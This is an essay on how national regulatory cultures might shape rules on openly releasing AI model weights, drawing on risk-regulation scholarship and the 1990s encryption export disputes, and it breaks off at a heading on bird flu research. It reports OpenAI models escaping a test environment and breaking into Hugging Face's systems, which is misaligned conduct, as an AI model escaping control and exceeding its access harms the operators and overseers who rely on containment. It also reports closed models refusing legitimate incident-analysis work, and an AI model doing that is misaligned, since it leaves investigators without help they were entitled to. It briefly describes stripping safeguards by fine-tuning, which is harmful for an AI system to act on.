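# How national regulatory cultures shape decisions about openly releasing powerful AI models

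## What open release of a model's weights means

Open release of an AI model means publishing its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it does. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. Developers in China, the United States and Europe release powerful models this way. Some governments exempt developers who do this from rules that bind others, some attach duties to the practice, and some want to license it as an export. Governments disagree partly about facts, such as how much a given model would help an attacker. They also disagree about what to do while the facts are uncertain, and about who has to prove what.

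### Weights and openness

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them gradually until the predictions are good, which for the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips. The trained weights are then a file, and every copy works as well as the original.

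A model's weights can fill an enormous file. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, technically called parameters. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model uses only 104 billion of them for any one piece of text, because it sends the text through 16 of its 896 specialised blocks. The computer still has to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory. Even at half a byte per weight, that takes about 1.4 terabytes, far more than any laptop has. A company can run a model of this size on its own servers. Laptops can run smaller versions, which developers make by training a compact model on the output of a large one or by rounding off the large model's weights.

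A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, stays under its provider's control, and customers reach it through an account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, although its training data and code may stay private. The developer of a fully open-source model also publishes the code and enough information about the data for others to rebuild the model. Most models advertised as open do not meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable releases with the definition from the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open software, and found that none supplied the required information about training data. A public consortium in Switzerland, however, released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

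The weights matter most to a regulator. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a researcher needs the data and code to reproduce a model, but anyone with only the weights can run it and adapt it to new uses. Licence terms do little to prevent this. Meta's terms for its open-weight models explicitly forbade military use, but the models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

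### What changes at release

The provider of a closed model can see and record what its customers ask, refuse requests, close accounts or change the model overnight. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. As Ferrari (2026) observes in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, OpenAI could produce them because they were stored on its servers. An open-weight model on a user's own machine sends nothing back, so the developer does not learn who runs it or for what.

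A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after releasing them openly. It can delete its own download page, but copies that others have downloaded keep working, and anyone who has a copy can share it.

Developers also lose control of a model's safeguards when they release its weights. Providers of closed models filter requests and answers on their servers and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. The filters are not part of the weights. The trained refusals are, but anyone who has the weights can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts thousands of versions whose refusals have been deliberately removed, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that removing them takes little money or expertise. Users can also weaken a model's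 refusals accidentally when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose.

Releasing a model's weights differs from most product approvals because a mistake can't be corrected later. A regulator that approves a medicine or a car can suspend the licence and order a recall, so it can decide on incomplete evidence. With open weights, ex post remedies, such as a lawsuit after harm, may compensate victims and make the next developer more careful, but they don't take the weights out of circulation. Only ex ante control, meaning rules that apply before release, can affect whether the weights are published, and there may be little time to apply it. Moonshot put K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, into its own apps on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so it had twelve days in which it could still have switched the model off.

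The release also takes effect in every country at once. A medicine enters one national market at a time, with each regulator making its own judgement, but weights uploaded in Beijing are available in Rome the same day, whether or not the Italian authorities approve. Governments can act against an online service, as when Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, from processing Italian data and Australia barred its app from official devices. Ferrari argues that such measures target the flow of users' data to servers in China, and a model on the user's own hardware creates no such flow. Hardware does slow the spread, since few people own a machine that can hold K3.

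### Openness and restraint

Much of the case for openness is that it reduces dependence on a model's provider. The customer of a closed model relies on a company, often a foreign one, that can raise its prices, change the model, cut off access or receive a court order for its records. An organisation that has downloaded the weights no longer relies on anyone for the model. It can keep its data in-house and adapt the model to a language or trade that no large provider serves. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds a related concern about competition, that a handful of closed providers could gather too much power and then win rules that keep newcomers out. Open models also push prices down. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, the closed model nearest to it on several tests.

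Open weights also let outsiders study and stress-test a model directly, without asking its maker. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, downloaded DeepSeek's weights, ran them on its own servers and documented censorship and security weaknesses. It could not have examined a closed foreign model so freely.

An incident in July 2026 gave defenders of open release their best example. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. The staff then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is a single case, but the problem is general because attackers and investigators may make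 the same requests, and an open model that helps investigators without refusing also helps attackers.

The case for restraint begins with the risk of misuse that a publisher cannot stop. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which the British government coordinated with experts from thirty countries, covered the risks of open release. Özcan and colleagues describe a broad consensus that future models will probably give people of average skill significant help with cyberattacks or with creating new pathogens. Abilities like these, which could cause mass harm if misused, are called dangerous capabilities. A closed provider may notice someone misusing its model and shut the account. The publisher of open weights will not notice the misuse and could not stop it, so one mistaken release is enough to create this risk.

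The two sides disagree about what to conclude from the record so far. Özcan and colleagues grant that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they do not treat this as evidence of safety, because the models keep getting more capable and a warning may come too late. This is a precautionary argument, which would restrict an activity before anyone has shown harm. Its weakness is that no record of safe use, however long, could answer it. The Brookings commentary puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and objects that calls to restrict Chinese open models cite threats with little or no evidence. As an alternative to a ban, Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, in which more capable models would face stricter conditions and some weights might go only to verified users.

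### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Almost any capable model could help a criminal with something, but so could a search engine. A release decision therefore depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, tested it, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than the open and closed models people already had. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts over time and that OpenAI set it for itself without outside oversight.

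Moonshot removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data, and the model did slightly worse on the company's hacking test than a version trained with that material, but much better than K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, in which a model receives the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, with a recently disclosed flaw and a short hint, and has three attempts to write a working attack. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and the version trained with the hacking material solved 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test.

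Suppose two regulators in different countries accept these numbers. The first compares K3.1 Pro with V4.1-Flash, the best open model in the test that attackers could already download. K3.1 Pro scores 4.7 points lower, so she concludes that releasing it adds nothing and that blocking it would deprive honest users while barely hindering attackers. The second compares it with K3, Moonshot's open model from three months earlier, and finds a rise of 47.7 points. He thinks V4.1-Flash is part of the same problem and doesn't justify adding to it.

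If regulators always measure from the latest release, each model in a series can add almost nothing while the series as a whole adds a great deal. If they measure from a fixed date, they end up forbidding what everybody already has. Moonshot uses a third baseline, closed models that have been public for at least three months, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind them. Maier cautions that nobody outside the company can check this on an internal test. The comparison also leaves out the monitoring that closed models have and open ones lack. Better testing would reduce the uncertainty about the scores, but it would not settle which baseline regulators should use.

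### Open models in late 2026

The strongest open models have been Chinese since 2025. The current leader is K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more training. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score on a common index. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Over the past two and a half years, flagship open models have mostly come out two to six months behind closed ones.

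Other measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap at about four months. Mozilla quotes that figure alongside its own estimate of 4.4 months for long tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which looks only at offensive cyber skills, estimates four to seven months in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). These figures compare models that the public can use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka cautions, so the gap between the best open model and the best model in existence is probably larger.

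People use open models heavily. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

### What a government can do

A government that faces such a release has roughly six choices, and it can combine them.

| Choice | What the government does | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
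| Promote | Funds, buys or publicly backs open models | Mostly its own developers and users |
| Exempt | Frees developers who publish their weights from duties that others carry | Developers under its law |
| Attach duties | Demands risk assessments, documents or incident reports | Developers under its law |
| Test | Measures a model's dangerous capabilities | Any model with public weights; others if the developer cooperates or the law compels it |
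| License as an export | Treats publication as a transfer of controlled technology that needs a permit | Developers under its jurisdiction, before they upload |
| Restrict use | Bars a model from official devices, public networks or certain sectors | Users on its own territory |

A government can stop an upload only through export licences or duties that apply before release, and only if it can enforce them against the developer. A country with no leading developer of its own can promote foreign open models, test them or restrict their use at home, but it cannot decide whether they are released. A country's position in the market therefore limits its options, whatever its regulatory culture.

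Even so, governments in similar positions may choose differently, and the two regulators above suggest one reason. Their choice of baseline depends on which risks a government acts on, who must prove what, who pays for harm and whose expertise counts. A country's lasting habits in these matters make up its regulatory culture, which researchers have long compared across countries in food, chemicals and medicines. Do such habits explain which of the six choices a government makes about open models, or would its market position and fear of rivals have led it to the same choice anyway?

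## How scholars compare national ways of regulating risk

Since at least the early 1980s, scholars have asked why rich democracies write different rules for the same chemicals, workplaces and medicines. Some compare how readily governments act before anyone has shown harm. Others compare how much governments leave to the courts after harm occurs, or what kind of evidence the public accepts. Each line of work suggests a different reason why governments might disagree about open-weight models.

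### Precaution: acting before proof

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argues that around 1990 Europe replaced the United States as the more cautious regulator of new risks. According to his summary in The Regulatory Review, an online magazine about regulation, American standards between 1960 and 1990 were usually stricter and more precautionary than European ones. His examples include pesticides, car emissions, ozone-depleting chemicals and the approval of new drugs. Since 1990 the European Union has more often adopted the stricter rules, which fits the usual picture of a cautious Europe and a bold United States.

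American regulators did take a cautious approach earlier. *Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff, 2005) describes how federal agencies treated suspected carcinogens under laws that required them to prevent harm before it appeared. The agencies assumed that no dose was safe, that risk fell in a straight line from high doses to low ones, and that people were as sensitive as the most sensitive test animal. Industry called this approach unscientific and expensive, and American officials later made similar complaints about European rules.

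Vogel attributes the reversal to politics and events. Vogel's 2003 essay traces Europe's new caution to regulatory failures, political developments and the EU's growing role. The best-known failure involved mad cow disease. British experts had advised that it would not spread from cattle to people, but in 1996 the government had to admit that it probably had. American politics moved the other way. A research brief from the Scholars Strategy Network dates the last major US environmental law to 1990. In 1995 Republicans hostile to regulation took control of Congress, and the EU admitted Sweden, Finland and Austria, all with strong environmental policies. American procedures also increasingly required strong scientific evidence of harm before a new rule, while the EU's precautionary principle let officials act on less evidence.

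Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, doubted that famous disputes could establish a pattern in how the two regulate risk, so they built a list of risks to sample from. They pooled 403 published lists, mostly from academic studies of how people perceive risk, which gave them 11,992 entries. After dropping entries from other regions and merging duplicates, they had 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 of them at random.

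For each risk and each year from 1970 to 2004, the researchers recorded which side had the stricter rule. They entered +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States, and 0 for a tie or when they could not tell. If the United States regulated a hazard in 1980 and Europe matched it in 1995, the score would be −1 for fifteen years and 0 for the other twenty, an average of −0.43. They also rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 3 and reported the averages with and without weighting by confidence.

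Across all 100 risks, the weighted average was 0.04 and the unweighted average −0.02, on a scale from −1 (stricter in the United States) to +1 (stricter in Europe). Neither average differs significantly from zero. The two sides were equally strict throughout on 33 risks, although the researchers found no rules on either side for 12 of those. Europe was stricter in every period on 11 risks and the United States on 9. Europe became relatively stricter over time on 21 risks and the United States on 14. The remaining 12 followed no simple pattern. The weighted average rose by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five, roughly equivalent to three risks in every hundred switching from stricter American to stricter European regulation.

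The direction of that change fits Vogel's claim, but the change is too small to suggest that Europe and the United States swapped regulatory approaches. The measurement is also rough. Two researchers scored every risk separately, and their weighted scores differed by 0.10 on average, more than the overall difference between Europe and the United States. They scored rules on paper, without checking enforcement, and gave trivial hazards as much weight as deadly ones. Vogel is mainly interested in new rules, but the scores cover every rule in force, including American rules from the 1970s, so a country can still score as strict decades after it stops writing strict rules.

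The same researchers later helped to produce a longer book on the question. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, summarise the book's conclusion that the claim that Europe is more precautionary rests largely on stereotypes, and that each side applies precaution to some risks and ignores it for others.

### Liability: waiting for the lawsuit

A government that writes few rules in advance may still control a risk through its courts, which can make companies pay for harm. Robert Kagan, a Berkeley scholar of law and politics, uses the term "adversarial legalism" for the American habit of making policy and settling disputes through lawyers and litigation. *American Adversarialism*, a review essay on his work, describes the two features he considers most important. The first is formal legal contestation, in which people press their interests by invoking legal rights and procedures,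 including against officials. The second is litigant activism, in which the parties and their lawyers find the evidence and frame the arguments. In many other countries, a judge or official does more of this work.

American lawsuits can change policy as well as compensate victims. Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes explain in The Regulatory Review's *Kagan the Explorer* (2013) that the parties can argue about the purpose and fairness of a rule as well as how it applies. Litigants used this openness to reform brutal prisons and expose the secrets of asbestos and tobacco companies. But such lawsuits are expensive, slow and unpredictable. Kagan would prefer to give officials more discretion and their opponents fewer chances to sue. Charles Epp, who reviewed his book, thought this unlikely soon, because Americans distrust both government and corporate power and believe in using the law themselves.

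Courts can substitute for rules because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Suppose a product has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $500,000 safeguard would cut that chance to 1%. The safeguard prevents $1 million of expected harm, so a company that must pay for all the harm will buy it even if no regulator knows it exists. But if the company has only $20 million to lose, the safeguard is worth only $200,000 to it, and it won't buy it. A company will also be tempted to do nothing if victims can rarely prove who hurt them. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works best where companies know more than regulators about the risk, and poorly where they cannot pay or can escape being sued.

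Shavell's two conditions for effective lawsuits are hard to meet with open-weight models. A stranger who downloaded the model would usually do the harm, perhaps after someone else had removed its safeguards, so a victim may struggle to show that the developer caused it. If the harm were a deadly epidemic, no developer could pay for the damage. But developers know their models better than any regulator does, which is a reason to keep some liability.

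Kagan's contrast between the United States and other countries is one of degree. *The Same Only Different*, a commentary on his book, points out that courts in other countries have grown much more willing to review legislation since the Second World War. But in the United States, every major statute is still likely to be challenged in court.

### Public reasoning: what counts as evidence

Officials need evidence they believe before they act on a risk, and juries need it before they award damages. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, calls a society's way of testing such evidence its civic epistemology. *Civic Epistemologies* defines this as the culturally specific ways in which the public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge. People rarely write these expectations down, but show them in how they run inquiries, choose advisers and argue in court.

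A simpler alternative explanation is that people reject expert advice because they don't understand the science. Eigi (2013), in *Knowing things in common*, describes how this explanation leads officials to survey the public's knowledge, find it lacking and send out more information. Climate change is hard to explain this way. Jasanoff (2011), in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, observes that governments failed to reach an agreement in Copenhagen even though scientists agreed to an unusual degree about global warming. She argues that people accept a scientific claim partly because they trust whoever speaks for it, and that what makes a speaker seem trustworthy varies by country.

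In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Jasanoff compared the United States, Britain and Germany on six dimensions, which Eigi restates as questions. The table lists her findings in plainer words.

| Dimension | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation: who makes and judges public knowledge? | Competing interest groups | Respected individuals with a record of public service | Recognised institutions that represent parts of society |
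| Accountability: why should the public believe experts and officials? | It starts from distrust, and legal challenge keeps them honest | It trusts people it has a relationship with | It trusts people because of the roles they hold |
| Demonstration: how do experts show that a claim is true? | By trying the technology out in society | By observation and experiment | By expert reasoning |
| Objectivity: what makes a decision look unbiased? | Formal methods, numbers and stated reasons | Consultation and negotiation | Negotiation and reasoned argument |
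| Expertise: what makes someone an expert? | Professional skill | Experience | Training, skill and experience |
| Visibility: can the public watch expert bodies at work? | Yes | Sometimes | Mostly not |

The differences are clearest in how each country picks its advisers. British officials look for people whose personal judgement they trust, often after long public service. German committees bring together members from the groups with a stake in the question, sometimes following a membership list in the statute, and the members are supposed to reach a reasoned position together. Americans look for professional standing and then worry that money or politics has corrupted the experts. In 2003, for example, the White House budget office proposed to supervise outside peer review of scientific documents that agencies used for regulation, which would have covered 200 or more drafts a year. The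 office said the plan would ensure good science, but scientific organisations saw it as political interference, and about two-thirds of the 187 written comments were critical.

Jasanoff finds a characteristic weakness in each arrangement. Britain's reliance on a few trusted people contributed to the mad cow failure. A German committee, once complete, has little room for citizens who think it left something out. In the United States, accusations that experts have sold out are constant, and because each side insists its own science is pure, nobody openly debates the value judgements that all risk assessments contain.

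### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered in the laboratory, for example to make maize survive a weedkiller. North American and European governments had access to much the same science when they regulated these crops, but their rules diverged sharply.

In 1986 the White House decided that existing laws on food, pesticides and plants were enough to regulate genetically modified products. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) explains that American policy treated genetic modification as an extension of older breeding methods, so regulators would judge a product regardless of how it was made. The EU's 1990 directives regulated the process, so genetic modification itself triggered a review, though the EU later moved partly towards product rules. In 2000, barely five years after the first commercial planting, the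 United States grew about two-thirds of the world's GM crops.

The EU authorised no new GM product between October 1998 and May 2004, and in June 1999 several EU governments declared that they would block new approvals. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delays at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had operated a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and had broken the rule against undue delay in approval procedures. The panel also found that national bans in six member states were not based on proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale, and the EU kept that requirement.

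Vogel's account fits this history well. A food scandal had destroyed trust, environmental parties were strong, and a few governments could stall the whole Union. But GM crops are only one of the thousands of risks that Hammitt and colleagues listed. Their sample included nine risks from food and agriculture, which averaged 0.03 with the confidence weighting and −0.11 without it. The GM dispute was therefore a misleading guide to Europe's general attitude to food.

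For Kagan the important point is how complaints were handled. Jasanoff notes that the American approach let the market try things out and left grievances to the courts. In 2006 traces of an unapproved experimental GM rice turned up in the American crop, and export buyers pulled back. The farmers sued Bayer, which had developed the rice, and in 2011 it agreed to pay up to $750 million. Germany relied on liability too, but its legislators settled who would pay before the harm occurred. Its 2004 law restricted the land available for GM crops, set up a national register of GM fields and required farmers who grew them to compensate neighbours whose crops they contaminated.

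Jasanoff's work offers an explanation for the difference between Britain and Germany, which Vogel and Kagan mostly do not address. British policy on GM crops was at first fairly permissive, although British experts worried from the start about the environmental effects of large-scale planting. After the mad cow scandal, the public stopped trusting the government's experts, and the government responded by consulting more people through a commission with a broad membership and a national debate called *GM Nation?* It then approved one variety of maize and refused two other crops. Germany had tried public hearings earlier, under a 1990 law that required them. The first concerned a field trial of modified petunias. Eigi describes how the researchers came ready to discuss the risks of the flowers, while environmental activists wanted to argue about whether genetic engineering was justified at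 all. The authorities approved the trial, and a few years later legislators dropped the requirement for hearings. This is consistent with Germany's preference for settling such questions through statutes or representative committees.

### Objections and replies

Cultural explanations can be circular. If lawsuits are the only evidence that Americans distrust officials, distrust can't also explain the lawsuits. Researchers can avoid this by looking for evidence of the habit outside the decision they want to explain. Jasanoff, in *Comparative Studies*, lists court decisions, press reports, cartoons, interviews and archives among her sources, and she finds the same national pattern across abortion, fertility treatment and GM crops. The political scientist Daniel Kelemen defends Kagan similarly in *Kagan the Comparativist* (The Regulatory Review, 2013), arguing that adversarial legalism can be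 broken down into separate features that researchers can look for individually.

Stem cell policy is a test of this defence. American policy favours trying things out, yet in 2001 President Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, while Britain was more permissive. Jasanoff argues that this is not an exception, because Bush was selling the idea of "life" to anti-abortion voters he needed. She may be right, but then ordinary electoral politics explains the one case that broke the pattern. A theory of national habits is much more convincing if its supporters say in advance what would count against it.

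Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, makes a related complaint, asking why scholars should compare countries if, as Jasanoff holds, one country cannot simply adopt another's approach. Her answer is that comparison makes people aware of alternatives. She is also working with other scholars on a more practical idea, which Jasanoff and Joly (2019), in *Sheila Jasanoff*, call "epistemic subsidiarity": authorities that divide responsibility for a problem should take account of the different ways of knowing it.

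The charge of stereotyping is harder to dismiss. Hammitt and colleagues conclude from their sample that there are no simple national styles of regulation. Jasanoff says she does not mean to label countries, and in a seminar reported in the STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, she left open how to deal with variation within a state. Her tables still give each country a single entry. These entries are best read as expectations that people in a country can appeal to when they accuse an official of acting badly, which leaves room for plenty of disagreement among them.

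Vogel's history also makes it hard to treat precaution as a lasting trait. If the United States was strict in the 1970s and reluctant to regulate by the 1990s, its level of caution changed with elections and scandals. Its reliance on courts and suspicion of captured experts lasted through both periods. So the way a country argues about risk looks like a better candidate for regulatory culture than how much risk it will accept.

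Scholars also disagree about which cases deserve attention. Hammitt and colleagues say that famous disputes are a biased sample, but concede that weighting trivial and serious hazards equally could hide a real difference on the serious ones. Replying to reviewers in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) agree with Vogel that his book and theirs together set a research agenda. Case selection is also a problem in studies of AI regulation. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) concludes that European AI governance mainly aims to slow technological disruption, but it compares the EU and the United States in only five areas, including privacy, healthcare and misinformation, which are too few to establish this for a whole continent.

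### What the theories predict for open-weight models

None of these scholars developed their theories for AI, so applying them takes some interpretation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on Jasanoff's idea to argue that people are more likely to accept AI rules when governments explain them in forms the public already trusts. The distinction between product and process also applies to AI. A product rule would depend on what a model can do, while a process rule would depend on how the developer made or released it, for instance whether the weights are public. A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, is also a process rule.

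| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vogel: Europe is now the more precautionary side | The EU places duties on open-weight developers before the US federal government does, makes them stricter and justifies them by harm that might happen | Washington restricts releases first or more strictly, or the EU waits for evidence of harm |
| Hammitt and colleagues: precaution varies by risk | Neither side leads overall; one may be stricter on privacy, say, and the other on weapons | One side is stricter on nearly every harm that open models could cause |
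| Kagan: Americans regulate through courts | Lawsuits shape American policy on open models, and opponents challenge new statutes in court; elsewhere officials and companies mostly settle matters between themselves | American agencies settle the question with little litigation, or courts matter as much in other countries |
| Shavell's logic, applied to Kagan's America: liability replaces rules | Lawmakers who protect developers from lawsuits demand safety duties in return, and those who expand liability impose fewer duties | Lawmakers regularly add both, or offer protection and ask for nothing |
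| Jasanoff: publics accept different kinds of evidence | Americans fight over numbers and accuse each other of biased science; Britain leans on tests by a small body of trusted experts; Germany has representative bodies negotiate and then writes clear categories into law | Officials in all three countries give the same reasons from the same kind of evidence, or Britain fixes its policy in statute before its experts have tested anything |
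| Jasanoff: product or process | American rules depend on a model's abilities; European rules depend on how the developer made or released it | An American rule applies simply because the weights are public, or a European rule considers only tested abilities |

The predictions are weakest for Asia. Vogel, Jasanoff, and Hammitt and colleagues based their comparisons on the United States and Western Europe, and Jasanoff's table has no column for China, South Korea, Japan or India. Kagan's argument extends a little further. It implies that where ministries have wide discretion and face few lawsuits, they are likely to steer developers through permits, guidance and private negotiation, and companies are unlikely to regularly take them to court over AI rules.

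Market position can also lead a government to act as a theory of culture predicts. A government whose companies all build on foreign open models has good reason not to restrict them, whatever its regulatory habits, so a lenient rule there is little evidence of its attitude to precaution. The most informative cases are those where a government acts against its commercial interest or where two governments with similar interests choose differently.

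## Two earlier disputes over publishing dangerous knowledge

A government can stop genetically modified crops in a field or at a port. Computer programs and scientific papers are harder to stop because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country. In 2011 and 2012 American and Dutch officials had to decide whether scientists could publish how they had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets. Both disputes, like open-weight models now, raised the question of whether a government can or should control something it cannot take back.

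### Encryption software as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government relied on intercepting foreign messages, and it put encryption software on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of mostly military items that require an export licence. A State Department official told the courts that the spread of such software would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications. The department did not have to show that any particular program had caused this harm.

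Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. He hurried it out because a Senate bill urged makers of communications systems to give the government a way to read messages. PGP soon spread abroad over the internet, and the government opened a criminal investigation into whether this broke export rules. It dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Zimmermann (1995) suggests in *Author's preface to the book* that the investigation made the program more popular.

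The book contained PGP's entire source code, the text of the program as programmers write it. Zimmermann reasoned that officials would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone might find in a library, and readers abroad could scan the pages back into a computer. The rules later explicitly exempted printed code, though the same text on a floppy disk needed an export licence. Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., the company that took over the program, cited the exemption in its licence for version 5.0. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), a post to a cryptography mailing list, describes how people then legally took the printed volumes to Europe, scanned them and recovered working source code.

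American law let people use any encryption they liked within the United States, but until 1999 people in France needed the government's permission to use strong encryption even for domestic messages.

### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse. He thought the distinction absurd, so he wrote Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export the source code, a paper describing the method and even instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, and the department then gave up its claim to control the paper. In December 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department,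 whose rules treated putting an encryption program on the internet as an export unless the publisher prevented foreigners from getting it.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The judges first asked whether source code counts as speech. A computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros. Programmers read source code, and cryptographers use it to state their ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority thought this argument was too broad, since computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and nobody would want officials to license speech for that reason.

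The judges then considered the licence requirement. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Here officials could refuse permission whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the President, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The majority held that rules this loose were unconstitutional. The government can sometimes justify prior restraint by proving that publication would cause immediate and irreparable damage to the country, but it did not argue this about Snuffle.

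Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought source code was mainly a tool. He argued that most people who download an encryption program want to keep their messages secret, and few want to discuss the program. He would have let Bernstein claim protection for his own academic work but left the rules in force for everyone else.

The court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge, who decided in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

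Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper but would need a licence to export an electronic copy containing the code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the constitution protects source code, but it gave more weight than the Ninth Circuit had to what code does. It said that judges should consider this when deciding whether a restriction is justified, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". Like Bernstein's case, Junger's went back to a lower court because the rules had changed. So did a third, *Karn v. US Department of State*, which the Belfer Center compares with the other two. Neither Bernstein nor Junger got a final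 ruling on whether the government may license the publication of code. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* concludes that outcomes generally depended on whether a court saw the software as expression or as a working device.

### The relaxation of 2000

The White House announced a new encryption policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory, and the rule followed in January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed people to publish encryption source code online without review, as long as they did not charge a fee for products built with it. They only had to email the government the web address or a copy of the code. If someone in an embargoed country then downloaded it, the publisher was not considered to have knowingly exported it there.

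The courts may have pushed the government towards this, but so did companies, which feared that the European Union would soon let its own firms export encryption more freely. The Bureau promised that American exporters would not suffer, and that October the government further relaxed controls on exports to EU members and eight other countries (Federal Register, 2000). In 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011), the same agency under a new name, stopped controlling much of the publicly available object code as well. It reasoned that controls achieve nothing when anyone can download the software.

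Vogel's account of a cautious Europe and a bold United States after 1990 does not fit this dispute. Washington was the restrictive side, and Europe had no single position, since France was stricter than Washington about domestic use. Hammitt and colleagues' finding that precaution varies from risk to risk fits better. Kagan's prediction also fits, since Americans who disliked the rules went to court and won important rulings. However, security and commerce could explain much of the dispute without any theory of culture. A government that intercepts messages around the world has a strong reason to fear encryption, but also a strong reason to relax its rules when its companies are losing sales.

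The international rules were already more permissive. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, including the United States and most of Europe, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its General Software Note exempts software "in the public domain". Privacy International's *Open-source software* quotes the definition of that term as software made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright alone does not disqualify a program. This exemption covers encryption, although the note's separate exemption for software sold over the counter does not. The American rules of the 1990s exempted other publicly available software but specifically excluded encryption.

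Free-software developers feared that a revision of the arrangement had removed the public-domain exemption. The GNU Project's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that this was a false alarm, but it warned that the United States was still seeking tighter rules. The exemption has since lasted for decades. Global Affairs Canada's control list exempts public-domain technology and basic scientific research. The EU's list has similar exemptions, and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records no changes to the list's general notes.

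### The bird flu papers in the United States

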